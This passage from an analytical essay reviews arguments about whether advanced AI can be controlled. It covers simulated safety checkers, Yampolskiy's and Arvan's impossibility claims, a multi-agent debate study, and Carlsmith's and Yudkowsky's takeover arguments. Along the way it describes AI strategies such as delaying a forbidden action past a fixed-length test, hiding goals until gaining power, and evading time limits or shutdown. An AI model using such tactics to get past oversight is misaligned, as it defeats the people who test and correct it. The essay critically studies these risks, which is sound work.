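Ethereum, a network on which people run programs that move digital money, relies on limits instead. It measures computation in units called gas, and *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed limiting each transaction to 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, units. The limit was introduced in an upgrade called Fusaka. Using about 252 million past transactions, Ethereum's *EIP-7825 Empirical Report* (2025) estimated that the limit would have affected 96,564 of them, or 0.04%. Nearly a fifth of those had asked for more gas than they needed. The limit ensures that every transaction finishes, so anyone can find out what a transaction does by running it, but it does not distinguish honest transactions from thefts.

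### Random programs and hostile ones

To measure how often short tests fail, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs could copy and compare small numbers, add or subtract one, jump to another instruction, publish a value or perform the forbidden action. About 1.6% of them, roughly 35,000, were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed the forbidden action by then.

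| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that the test passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0% of the shortest programs, rising to 30.2% of the longest |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | none |

Most of the unsafe programs misbehaved almost at once, with a median of two to six steps depending on program length. The slowest in the sample took 123. Calude and Stay give a theoretical reason to expect something like this in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*. They assume a probability distribution over running times and calculate how long a random program must run before its chance of ever stopping falls below any chosen level. Performing a forbidden action late is much like stopping late, so it should be rare too.

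The absence of errors at 128 steps is a little less impressive than it looks, because Pérez-Acle counted a program only if its true status could be established, for example when it stopped or returned to an earlier state. The excluded programs are the most likely to do something unexpected after a long time.

Longer tests also did not remove one kind of error. A test of confidentiality wrongly rejected 5,433 programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. All of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so when the test ended, the program had always published more of the sequence for one secret than for the other.

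The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers at each of eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. Each checker was given a program that ran the checker on its own code and did the opposite of what it predicted. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time, while the other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the limit. At the longest limit, that checker simulated 512 steps, which would have been enough to catch every unsafe program in the random sample. The same method can therefore be very safe on average and fail completely in the worst case.

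A wrong answer isn't always dangerous, though. One of the seven losing checkers forbids everything. It scored zero because the program written against it stops without doing harm, so "forbidden" is the wrong answer. Somebody who wants sufficient control should care much more about losses in which the checker permitted a harmful program, as the half-limit checker did.

Pérez-Acle does not claim that current AI agents will fail, or estimate a probability of harm. The forbidden action is one specified event, and the gatekeeper has the exact rule, so the problem of defining harm does not arise. Pérez-Acle also warns that a different population of programs would give different rates.

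The paper nevertheless concludes that the obstruction is rare "on ordinary plans", which is more than the simulations show. Nobody writes ordinary software by choosing instructions at random. Useful programs are also much longer than the ones tested, and many do important things late for innocent reasons. For example, a payroll program might not reach some of its instructions until the end of the tax year.

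A program written to deceive can wait as long as its author likes. One of Pérez-Acle's examples counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3. A random program will seldom do this, but an AI that knew about a 4,096-step test could get past it by setting d to 2,047. A gatekeeper that also read the code might notice the countdown, so the AI would have to hide it better.

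## Yampolskiy, Arvan and Zenil: three conclusions from the impossibility of certainty

Roman Yampolskiy, Marcus Arvan and Hector Zenil all argue that nobody can be certain an advanced AI will stay safe, but they disagree about what follows. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot achieve enough control over superintelligence. Arvan, a philosopher, wants society to police AI as it polices people. The computer scientist Zenil and three co-authors want many different AI systems that keep one another in check.

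### Yampolskiy's worst case

Yampolskiy (2020) asked in *On Controllability of AI* how humanity could stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence greater than its own. A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2022, and a book in 2024.

Both papers concentrate on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy chose this case because it is the hardest, so a method that controlled such an AI should also work on weaker ones. He expects technology to reach that level eventually, and thinks people will get only one attempt at control. He leaves average and easy cases to future work, and says that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is already "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

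We can't conclude anything about easier cases from an impossibility proof for the hardest one. Even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may be able to control an AI that can't rewrite itself. Starting with the hardest case still makes sense for someone looking for a method that always works.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!":

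- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and might stop at a gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated control all fail to give people both safety and control with 100% certainty. His argument against explicit control is a paradox in which an AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or not. Delegated control puts the AI in charge, and he expects its values to differ from ours. Implicit and aligned control are compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

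The paradox is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of more than 40 such results, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge that the proof covers only explicit control and relies on "degenerate conditions". They add that it applies equally to humans. For example, a taxi driver can't obey the order "Disobey!" but will still stop when the passenger asks.

Yampolskiy also borrows impossibility results from other fields. For example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970 that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem is about optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for instance, can keep a room comfortable without a detailed model of the house. The theorem is therefore less discouraging than it sounds for anyone who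 hopes to regulate something cleverer than they are.

### A perpetual safety machine

*Why They Disagree* sets out the premises of an argument Yampolskiy made in a podcast interview, where he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out perpetual motion, and he thinks a "perpetual safety machine" is impossible too. He argues that AI systems will keep learning, changing themselves and dealing with malicious people, and that formal verification can approach 100% certainty but never reach it. A self-modifying AI could also store parts of its code outside itself, where a guarantee about the original program would not cover them. He adds that people can't recover from extinction as they can from a cyberattack.

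The comparison with perpetual motion goes further than the proofs do. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, but some programs are permanently safe, such as the 200-state model of the lift. The comparison works better for a real machine in a changing world, where parts wear out and nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

But people rarely need perpetual motion. A watch with a five-year battery is good enough if its owner can replace the battery. Temporary control of a superintelligence might also be good enough if people could keep renewing it and could survive a lapse.

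Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who appeared on the same podcast, is optimistic about this. He argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. According to *Why They Disagree*, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

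### The step from "not certain" to "not enough"

Yampolskiy's main argument can be set out as follows:

1. Nobody can be certain that a self-improving superintelligence will stay safe and under control for ever.
2. If it does not, humanity could become extinct.
3. Where extinction is possible, anything short of a perfect guarantee is not enough.
4. Therefore, no control that people can achieve over such a superintelligence is enough.

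The impossibility proofs support only the claim about certainty. The conclusion also depends on the third step, the no-partial-safety premise. Yampolskiy writes both in 2020 and in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that where existential impacts are possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

He gives little support for this premise. He says society will not tolerate mistakes from such capable machines, even if they make fewer than people do. That is a prediction about public opinion, and the public could be too cautious. He also says the impact of AI grows with its capability, which is a good reason to demand a lower probability of failure from more capable systems, but not a probability of zero.

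Taken literally, the premise seems to imply that cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to one in a billion is pointless. Yampolskiy's remarks to Hunt showed that he doesn't believe this. He also describes a compromise in which people give up some of an AI's capability in return for some control. He says the resulting system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk".

The premise is more plausible as a rule about permission, under which partial safety is worth having but doesn't make it acceptable to build a superintelligence. This would fit Yampolskiy's recommendations to consider moratoriums and partial bans on some kinds of AI, and to investigate collections of narrow AI systems as an alternative to a single all-powerful one. His proofs don't address the ethical question of whether the irreversibility of extinction justifies such a strict rule.

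In places Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that a controllable superintelligence cannot exist. The proofs don't establish this, because a system can be safe even if nobody can prove that it is. He also predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail. If that is right, even someone who asks only for sufficient control should be worried, and the no-partial-safety premise is unnecessary.

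He expects failure partly because safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible designs. He treats the first human-level AI as "essentially randomly drawn" from those that are easiest to make. But developers don't choose designs at random. Most ways of assembling aircraft parts would produce something that can't fly, but engineers still build aircraft that fly. His argument would be more convincing with evidence that the methods developers actually use tend to produce unsafe systems.

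### Arvan's two rules

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction, such as the halting problem, rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". A probabilistic guarantee has to rest on evidence, and Arvan argues that safety research can never produce good enough evidence.

Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article from 2025, is Arvan's summary of a proof he published in the journal AI & Society. He asks readers to compare two rules that a language model might have learned:

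- *Always honest*: tell humans the truth.
- *Honest until powerful*: tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve its own goals.

A model would behave identically under either rule until that date, so no earlier test of its behaviour could show which rule it was following. The date has now passed without an AI taking over, but the same argument works with any later date. Arvan concludes that researchers can't find out whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves, and that safety tests can at best create an illusion of safety.

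The problem is not specific to AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy trace such limits on learning from experience to David Hume and to Nelson Goodman, who gave the problem its best-known modern form. Goodman defined "grue" so that a stone is grue if someone first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If that date is in the future, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. If Arvan's argument ruled out all reasonable confidence about untested cases, it would also rule out reasonable confidence about those emeralds.

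### Does the argument reach probabilities?

Two hypotheses can fit the data equally well without being equally probable. Bayes' theorem says how evidence should change their relative odds:

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × (probability of the results if the model is honest until powerful ÷ probability of the results if it is always honest)

Both rules predict the same test results, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay as they were.

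Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is always honest, a 9% chance that it lies openly, and a 1% chance that it is honest until powerful. The model then passes tests that would have exposed open lying. The chance that it is always honest rises to 90/91, or nearly 99%, so the tests have provided some assurance. But the chance that it is honest until powerful has also risen, from 1% to about 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce it.

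Arvan emphasises that infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of test data, but their number alone doesn't make them likely. Suppose the rule "start lying on day *n*" has a probability of 1% divided by 2<sup>*n*</sup>. There are infinitely many such rules, one for each day, but their combined probability is only 1%.

So Arvan's argument limits probabilistic assurance without ruling it out. The developer's final estimate depends on the initial 1%, which has to come from somewhere other than the tests.

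Simplicity is one possible justification, but it counts much less against strategic deception than against a rule with an arbitrary date. "Always honest" is shorter than a rule with a special date in it, but "say whatever serves my goals" is also short, and an AI that followed it would tell the truth during tests if that helped it gain power. Arvan is worried about strategic deception because the best way for an AI to pursue misaligned goals may be to hide them.

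The "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy also discuss, show that some assumption is unavoidable. If every possible learning problem is equally likely, all methods of learning from data do equally well on average. A method can do better only if the world has some structure that suits it. The developer therefore needs assumptions about what training tends to produce, and evidence for them. Researchers could gather some of this evidence by training models to hide a goal and checking whether inspectors find it.

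Inspectors could also look inside the model. An AI that is honest only until it gains power must somehow detect whether it has gained it, while an always-honest AI doesn't need to use that information to decide whether to lie. Arvan replies that research on a model's inner workings also covers only a tiny fraction of possible situations. This is a serious objection to methods that explain only parts of a network, but it doesn't rule out inspection in principle, because two programs can behave identically in every test and still have visibly different code.

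Asking the AI to explain itself is less promising. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that several explanations will usually fit the same decision, so a misaligned AI can offer one that sounds benevolent. An inspector would need a full record of the computation, or something equivalent, to tell which explanation is true.

Arvan also points out that no AI has ever had power over humanity, so no test has covered that situation. A developer who tests an AI on a sample of ordinary requests can learn a lot about how it will handle similar requests next month, but much less about what it would do if it controlled critical infrastructure. Simulations can provide some of the missing evidence, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave well only during the test.

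Scientific American lists several incidents as evidence that alignment is failing. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a philosophy professor, and a research system from Sakana AI rewrote its own code to get around a time limit. These incidents show that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour. But people noticed them quickly, so they are examples of open misbehaviour, not of an AI that waits to misbehave until it has power.

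### Police for AI

Arvan proposes treating AI as societies treat people, "through police, military and social practices" that reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave. He says this could make AI "adequately aligned". Since police forces don't prevent every crime, this is a form of sufficient control rather than a perfect guarantee, although he doesn't state an acceptable level of risk.

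The remedy's great advantage is that nobody needs to know which rule the AI has learned. An AI that is honest only until it becomes powerful will stay honest as long as it doesn't gain power. But this works only while people, or AI systems on their side, are stronger than the AI they are policing, because the threat of shutdown will not deter an AI that can prevent shutdown.

Arvan's argument also applies to his own remedy. Even if deterrence has worked perfectly so far, the data fit both "obey the law" and "obey the law until the police are too weak". If Arvan replies that he is asking only for adequate safety, not certainty, he should accept the same standard for developers who rely on tests and inspections.

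### Many AI systems instead of one

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), with Zenil as senior author, propose something similar in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, but with AI systems doing the policing. Under their proposal, called "agentic neurodivergence", developers would deliberately give AI agents different goals and ways of reasoning, so that no single agent could dominate and others could counteract a harmful one.

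Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) begin their argument in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* with an impossibility proof, set out in an earlier version of the paper. They adapt the halting-problem argument to an AI agent whose answers settle down only if a Turing machine it simulates stops, so no procedure can always determine whether an agent's answers will settle down.

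This doesn't establish the paper's claim that misalignment is inevitable. An agent could settle on a harmful answer, or keep switching between harmless ones, so the proof isn't directly about alignment. Even if it were, undecidability is compatible with some agents being aligned.

The paper also claims that the same proof makes it impossible to steer an AI. If this meant that nobody can influence an AI, the paper's proposal would fail, because it relies on agents influencing one another. Zenil is more careful in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), where he says that sufficiently strong AI "cannot be fully controlled or predicted" but that agents can influence one another. On that reading, the proof rules out guaranteed steering and alignment but leaves room for imperfect versions of both.

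Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue for diversity partly on the grounds that the probability of all agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially with their number, provided that their objectives are "orthogonal", or unrelated. Suppose each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of becoming harmful. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Adding agents therefore helps only if the harmless ones can stop the harmful ones. Yampolskiy, by contrast, says in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that multiple AIs are harder to make safe than one.

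Unrelated objectives don't make failures independent, either. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in shared training data makes every agent harmful, the risk that all of them fail is at least 1%, however many there are. The paper itself suggests that the similarities observed between models may come from shared biases in training data.

### An experiment with debating models

To test the proposal, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics, including universal basic income, euthanasia and the exploitation of nature. One question was how to protect non-human life most effectively, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The models took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The study covered 1,029 comments.

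In one group, a human expert tried to provoke proprietary models, such as ChatGPT, into questioning human-centred values. In the other, the researchers told two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to provoke the rest of the group with contrarian or extreme arguments.

The main measure was an "opinion stability index", weighted 40% on whether a comment's meaning fit the recent conversation, 30% on the stability of the text's complexity, and 30% on the stability of its emotional tone. The researchers counted an opinion change when the index fell below a threshold. They attributed the change to a provocateur if, for example, the provocateur had recently made a comment with a similar meaning. They also clustered comments by meaning to measure diversity.

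| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | one human | two AI models |
| Clusters of meaning | at most 5 | more than 12 |
| Change in meaning between consecutive comments, from 0 to 1 | mostly below 0.4 | up to 1.0 |
| Opinion changes | few | many |
| Most easily influenced model | LLaMA | openchat |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models form a more diverse and therefore more resilient ecosystem. But the groups differed in more than their models. The proprietary group had one human provocateur, while the open group had two AI provocateurs, and the researchers acknowledge that the second provocateur probably explains some of the extra variety. The division between open and proprietary models is also blurred, because the proprietary group included LLaMA and Mistral, and the preprint lists versions of both among the open models.

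The index is an uncertain guide to opinions. A model can change its tone, or write a more complex reply, without changing its mind. The threshold is also relative, since the researchers set it at the median score for the topic minus half the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. If the scores are spread symmetrically, that is exactly the lower quartile, so a quarter of the comments will fall below it even in a very stable debate. (The researchers kept the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, which prevents this if all the scores are high.)

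The larger problem is that the reported results don't measure safety, because they describe what models said, not whether one agent stopped another from doing harm. The provocateurs pushed the other models towards extreme positions, and open models moved more easily. This could be a weakness, because a harmful AI might win over the systems that are supposed to restrain it.

King's College London reported that the rigidity of commercial models "made them harder to correct if already off course", but the preprint says only that rigidity could have this effect. The published debates did not test this, which would require trying to correct a proprietary model that was already misaligned. A more direct test of the whole proposal would simulate one agent with a harmful goal and the means to pursue it, vary the number and diversity of the other agents, and count how often they prevented the harm.

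### How much safety is enough

Someone can accept all of Yampolskiy's mathematics and still reject his conclusion. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts the "Disobey!" paradox and the halting-problem proof, and agrees that superintelligence is the most significant existential risk from AI. But Haider concludes that people should stop pursuing perfect control, put their resources into detecting and limiting dangerous behaviour, and accept "a small but non-zero error rate".

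Suppose a developer could show, with evidence everyone accepted, that a superintelligence had less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever causing a catastrophe. Under the no-partial-safety premise, the developer still shouldn't build it. Haider might allow it. Arvan and Zenil could hardly object that the evidence falls short of certainty, because police and rival AI systems can't provide certainty either. A new theorem about what programs can prove would not resolve this disagreement.

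Brcic and Yampolskiy say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but they leave open "how much is enough?" and compare the problem to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Similarly, if extinction were infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any finite benefit of AI.

But then a one-in-a-billion risk would have the same infinite expected loss as a 50% risk, and we could not explain why safer AI is better, as Yampolskiy says it is. If the loss is enormous but finite, some risks are small enough to be worth taking for a large enough benefit. Mathematics can help work out how small, but only after people have decided how bad extinction would be and what benefits would justify risking it.

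## Carlsmith and Yudkowsky: arguments for catastrophe that need only likely failure

The best-known arguments for AI catastrophe start from a prediction that control will probably fail, rather than from the impossibility of certainty, as Yampolskiy does. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that advanced AI systems are "likely", under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, warns in its guide *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that such systems "could successfully disempower humanity". Such a prediction could come true even if perfect control were possible, because people might not discover how to achieve it in time, or might not bother.

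### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith (2021) gives the most explicit version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans to achieve objectives and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

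Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the premises above it are true:

| Premise | What it claims about the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
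| Damage | Some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% |
| Takeover | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the median person there was.

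Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The product of these probabilities also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and any risk after 2070.

None of the six premises states that control is impossible. The alignment premise comes closest, but it states only that safe systems are harder to build than dangerous ones that look just as good in a demonstration. That could be true because safe systems cost ten times as much. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains a similar premise, that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and adds that competition may tempt developers to deploy the imperfectly controlled ones.

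Carlsmith also doesn't require safety in every situation. He calls a system "fully aligned" if its objectives would never lead it to misbehave on any input that the laws of physics allow, and "practically aligned" if they never lead it to misbehave on the inputs it actually receives. An AI that would seize power only if it heard that every government had collapsed is not fully aligned, but it is practically aligned as long as it never hears this. Practical alignment is weaker than worst-case safety because it ignores inputs the system never receives, but stricter than average-case safety because it doesn't allow even one failure on the inputs the system does receive.

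Carlsmith considers full alignment very desirable and expects it to be very difficult, but writes that "it's practical alignment that we care about". He took a similar view in 2025, writing on *Joe Carlsmith Audio* that AIs with alien motivations can follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A proof that nobody can guarantee full alignment would therefore be only indirect evidence for his alignment premise.

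### If alignment is certainly much harder

We can see how much depends on the alignment premise by raising it from 40% to 100% and leaving the others alone:

0.65 × 0.80 × 1 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 12.8%

The risk is two and a half times as high, but on these numbers humanity still has about an 87% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe before 2070. APS systems might not arrive by then, or might not be useful enough to build. People might also respond to smaller failures before a large one. Carlsmith expects a good number of these "warning shots", and thinks they could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power. He is pessimistic about international coordination, which is one reason he doesn't assign lower probabilities to the damage and takeover premises.

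The calculation slightly understates the effect of a real impossibility, because "much harder" is weaker than "impossible". If nobody could build a practically aligned APS system, the damage premise should get a probability above 65%. Setting the alignment, damage and takeover premises all to 100% gives 49%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether anyone will build APS systems by 2070.

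Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress, and his 2021 estimate of 65% for feasibility looks low in late 2026. Raising only that premise to 100% increases his overall estimate to 7.9%. Raising alignment difficulty to 100% as well increases it to 19.8%, so faster AI progress has an effect comparable to greater pessimism about alignment.

The argument also relies on Carlsmith's expectation that AI systems that plan well will seek money, computing power and continued existence by default, because these help with almost any objective. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The experiment shows that training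 can produce resource-gathering that nobody asked for. Carlsmith acknowledges that the environment was very simple, so the experiment is weak evidence about attempts to take over the world.

### Yudkowsky's low bar

Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, but his standard for success is even lower. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like those of humans, will kill everyone. He says at the start that he is not asking for provable alignment or certainty. "If there are any survivors," he writes, "you solved alignment." He would accept a powerful AGI that did one crucial task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

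This is almost the opposite of the no-partial-safety premise. Yudkowsky even thinks that a developer who made extinction clearly less than near-certain could probably bring the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar because he expects near-certain extinction unless someone carries out a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop every other developer from building an AGI that destroys the world. If he is right, a 49% chance of a billion deaths is an improvement. It would be a terrible risk to take if people could simply refrain from building AGI, so we shouldn't read the bar as the level of risk that a regulator ought to allow.

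Yudkowsky also writes that he is not claiming alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing knowledge to an advance in neural networks. For decades most networks used a complicated function called the sigmoid, until researchers adopted a very simple one that replaces negative numbers with zero and works much better. He suspects that alignment also has simple, reliable solutions, but that nobody will find them in time.

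### Only one critical attempt

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting failure can be set out in steps:

1. While AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, researchers can make mistakes and learn from them.
2. At some point a system becomes capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.
3. The methods that are supposed to keep it aligned have, until then, been tried only on weaker systems.
4. Those methods will probably fail on the more capable system.
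5. If they fail, nobody will be left to try again.

Without retries, the chance of finding an alignment method that works can be much lower. If each method has an independent 10% chance of working, a field that can test 20 of them and survive the failures has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 10% for a field that has to stake everything on one method.

But the lack of a second attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. A first parachute jump also has to work, and it nearly always does, because other people have tested the equipment. Yudkowsky therefore needs separate reasons for step 4, and he gives several. Developers can't train an AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so whatever it learns in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. Some problems may appear only when an AI can defeat its operators. Like Arvan, he thinks a misaligned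 AI could pass tests by hiding its goals. Finally, he expects that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it, which leaves little time for caution.

In a 2024 post, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith identifies the critical attempt with the first time AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and asks whether such a point has to come at all. He also notes that people sometimes get complex technology right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real thing. The disagreement is therefore largely about how similar a weaker AI is to one that could take over.

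*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects further replies to Yudkowsky. In one, Sam Marks objects that talk of a first critical try downplays what people can learn from noncritical tries. On this view, AIs may start to deceive people before they are any good at it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy based on a similar hope, in which safeguards let developers catch and fix a misaligned model even if nobody has solved alignment, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

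Developers have caught current models deceiving people and resisting shutdown. This makes misalignment look more likely, but it also gives researchers failures to study while the stakes are lower. Yudkowsky would reply that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. If so, researchers who detect fewer failures in next year's models would need other evidence to tell whether those models are safer or just better at hiding.

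### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a prediction in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though its title sounds like a law of nature. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, instead of writing it line by line, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Training favours systems that pursue goals effectively, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't let developers choose the goals, and that the goals it produces are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values. They predict that a superintelligence would then take the resources people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone.

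They compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. We can be confident of losing to Stockfish even though we can't predict its moves. The comparison also shows how an outcome can be very unlikely without being impossible, since no theorem rules out a beginner playing a perfect game by luck.

Critics mostly questioned the evidence. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to make "an evidence-based scientific case". Calling an outcome "vanishingly unlikely" requires evidence about what training produces, as does Yampolskiy's reference to "randomly drawn" designs. A critic could accept the chess comparison and still doubt that the AI would act against us.

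Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to halt development of large, general AI systems everywhere, perhaps with exceptions for narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If a halt is feasible, nobody has to accept Yudkowsky's 50% risk.

### A contest with a faster opponent

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, uses stronger language about control than Yudkowsky does. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he describes superintelligence as "fundamentally uncontrollable by humans". He says meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A developer could have all five abilities and still face some risk, so this standard is weaker than a perfect guarantee.

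Aguirre first argues that control is a contest, in which people would face a faster, more strategic and more capable opponent. His second argument applies even to a perfectly aligned superintelligence, which would think too fast and too deeply for people to control it in a meaningful way. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the normal rate, so that a year feels like about a week, while the company keeps growing. He also argues that competition pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI and to neglect safeguards.

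Aguirre cites results from computer science and control theory in support, but these arguments differ in kind from the halting-problem proof. If the superintelligence were slowed down a thousandfold, there would still be no procedure that could decide in every case whether HaltHarm would do harm, because undecidability doesn't depend on speed. But the slow executive would now be the fast one, and people would have much more time to notice an attack and respond. Similarly, making the supervisors much cleverer would improve their chances in the contest but wouldn't help them decide the halting problem.

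The outcome of a contest also depends on where each side starts. Aguirre thinks people would lose "regardless of initial constraints", but even a chess grandmaster can't win with only a king. Unlike a player with a lone king, though, an AI that can earn money, copy itself and persuade people can gain resources during the contest. An important practical question is how tightly developers can restrict a superintelligence and still get useful work out of it.

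Aguirre writes that controlled superintelligence might in theory be possible if developers used formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, but that this would require reversing current priorities almost completely. "Fundamentally uncontrollable" is therefore best read as a claim about the systems developers are now on course to build.

### Catastrophe with control, and loss of control without catastrophe

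Catastrophe doesn't require an uncontrollable AI. Developers could have ways to control an AI and not use them. Carlsmith expects some to deploy systems they know may be misaligned because a rival might otherwise get ahead. An owner could also use a perfectly obedient AI to attack others. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen considers this sort of danger more fundamental than an AI that escapes. He says the problem is the "raw power" that superintelligence will confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies.

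*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 12% chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe if people develop AGI by 2070, with about 6 percentage points from loss of control and about 6 from other causes. These estimates are subjective, like Carlsmith's, but if they are right, a perfect solution to the control problem would remove only about half the risk.

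Loss of control doesn't guarantee catastrophe either. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain power and doesn't threaten humanity's future. Yudkowsky describes a much more powerful AI, a "Sovereign" whose goals match exactly what people would want if they had thought things through. People couldn't stop it, but they wouldn't need to. He thinks building one is far too difficult to achieve on a first attempt, which is a weaker claim than saying it's impossible.

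*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that even a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. The argument draws on evolutionary biology, game theory, and how agents that all have power over one another tend to reach a stable arrangement. It is therefore less reassuring about an AI that no longer has anything to fear from people. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on such an AI having reasons to be nice.

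Drawing on Aguirre's paper, the newsletter Import AI (2025) warns that humanity might avoid extinction but find that it has disempowered itself. Carlsmith assigns his last premise a probability of 95%, which leaves a 5% chance that an unintended loss of power would not be an existential catastrophe. He adds that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose this deliberately rather than have it forced on them.

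### What an impossibility proof could add

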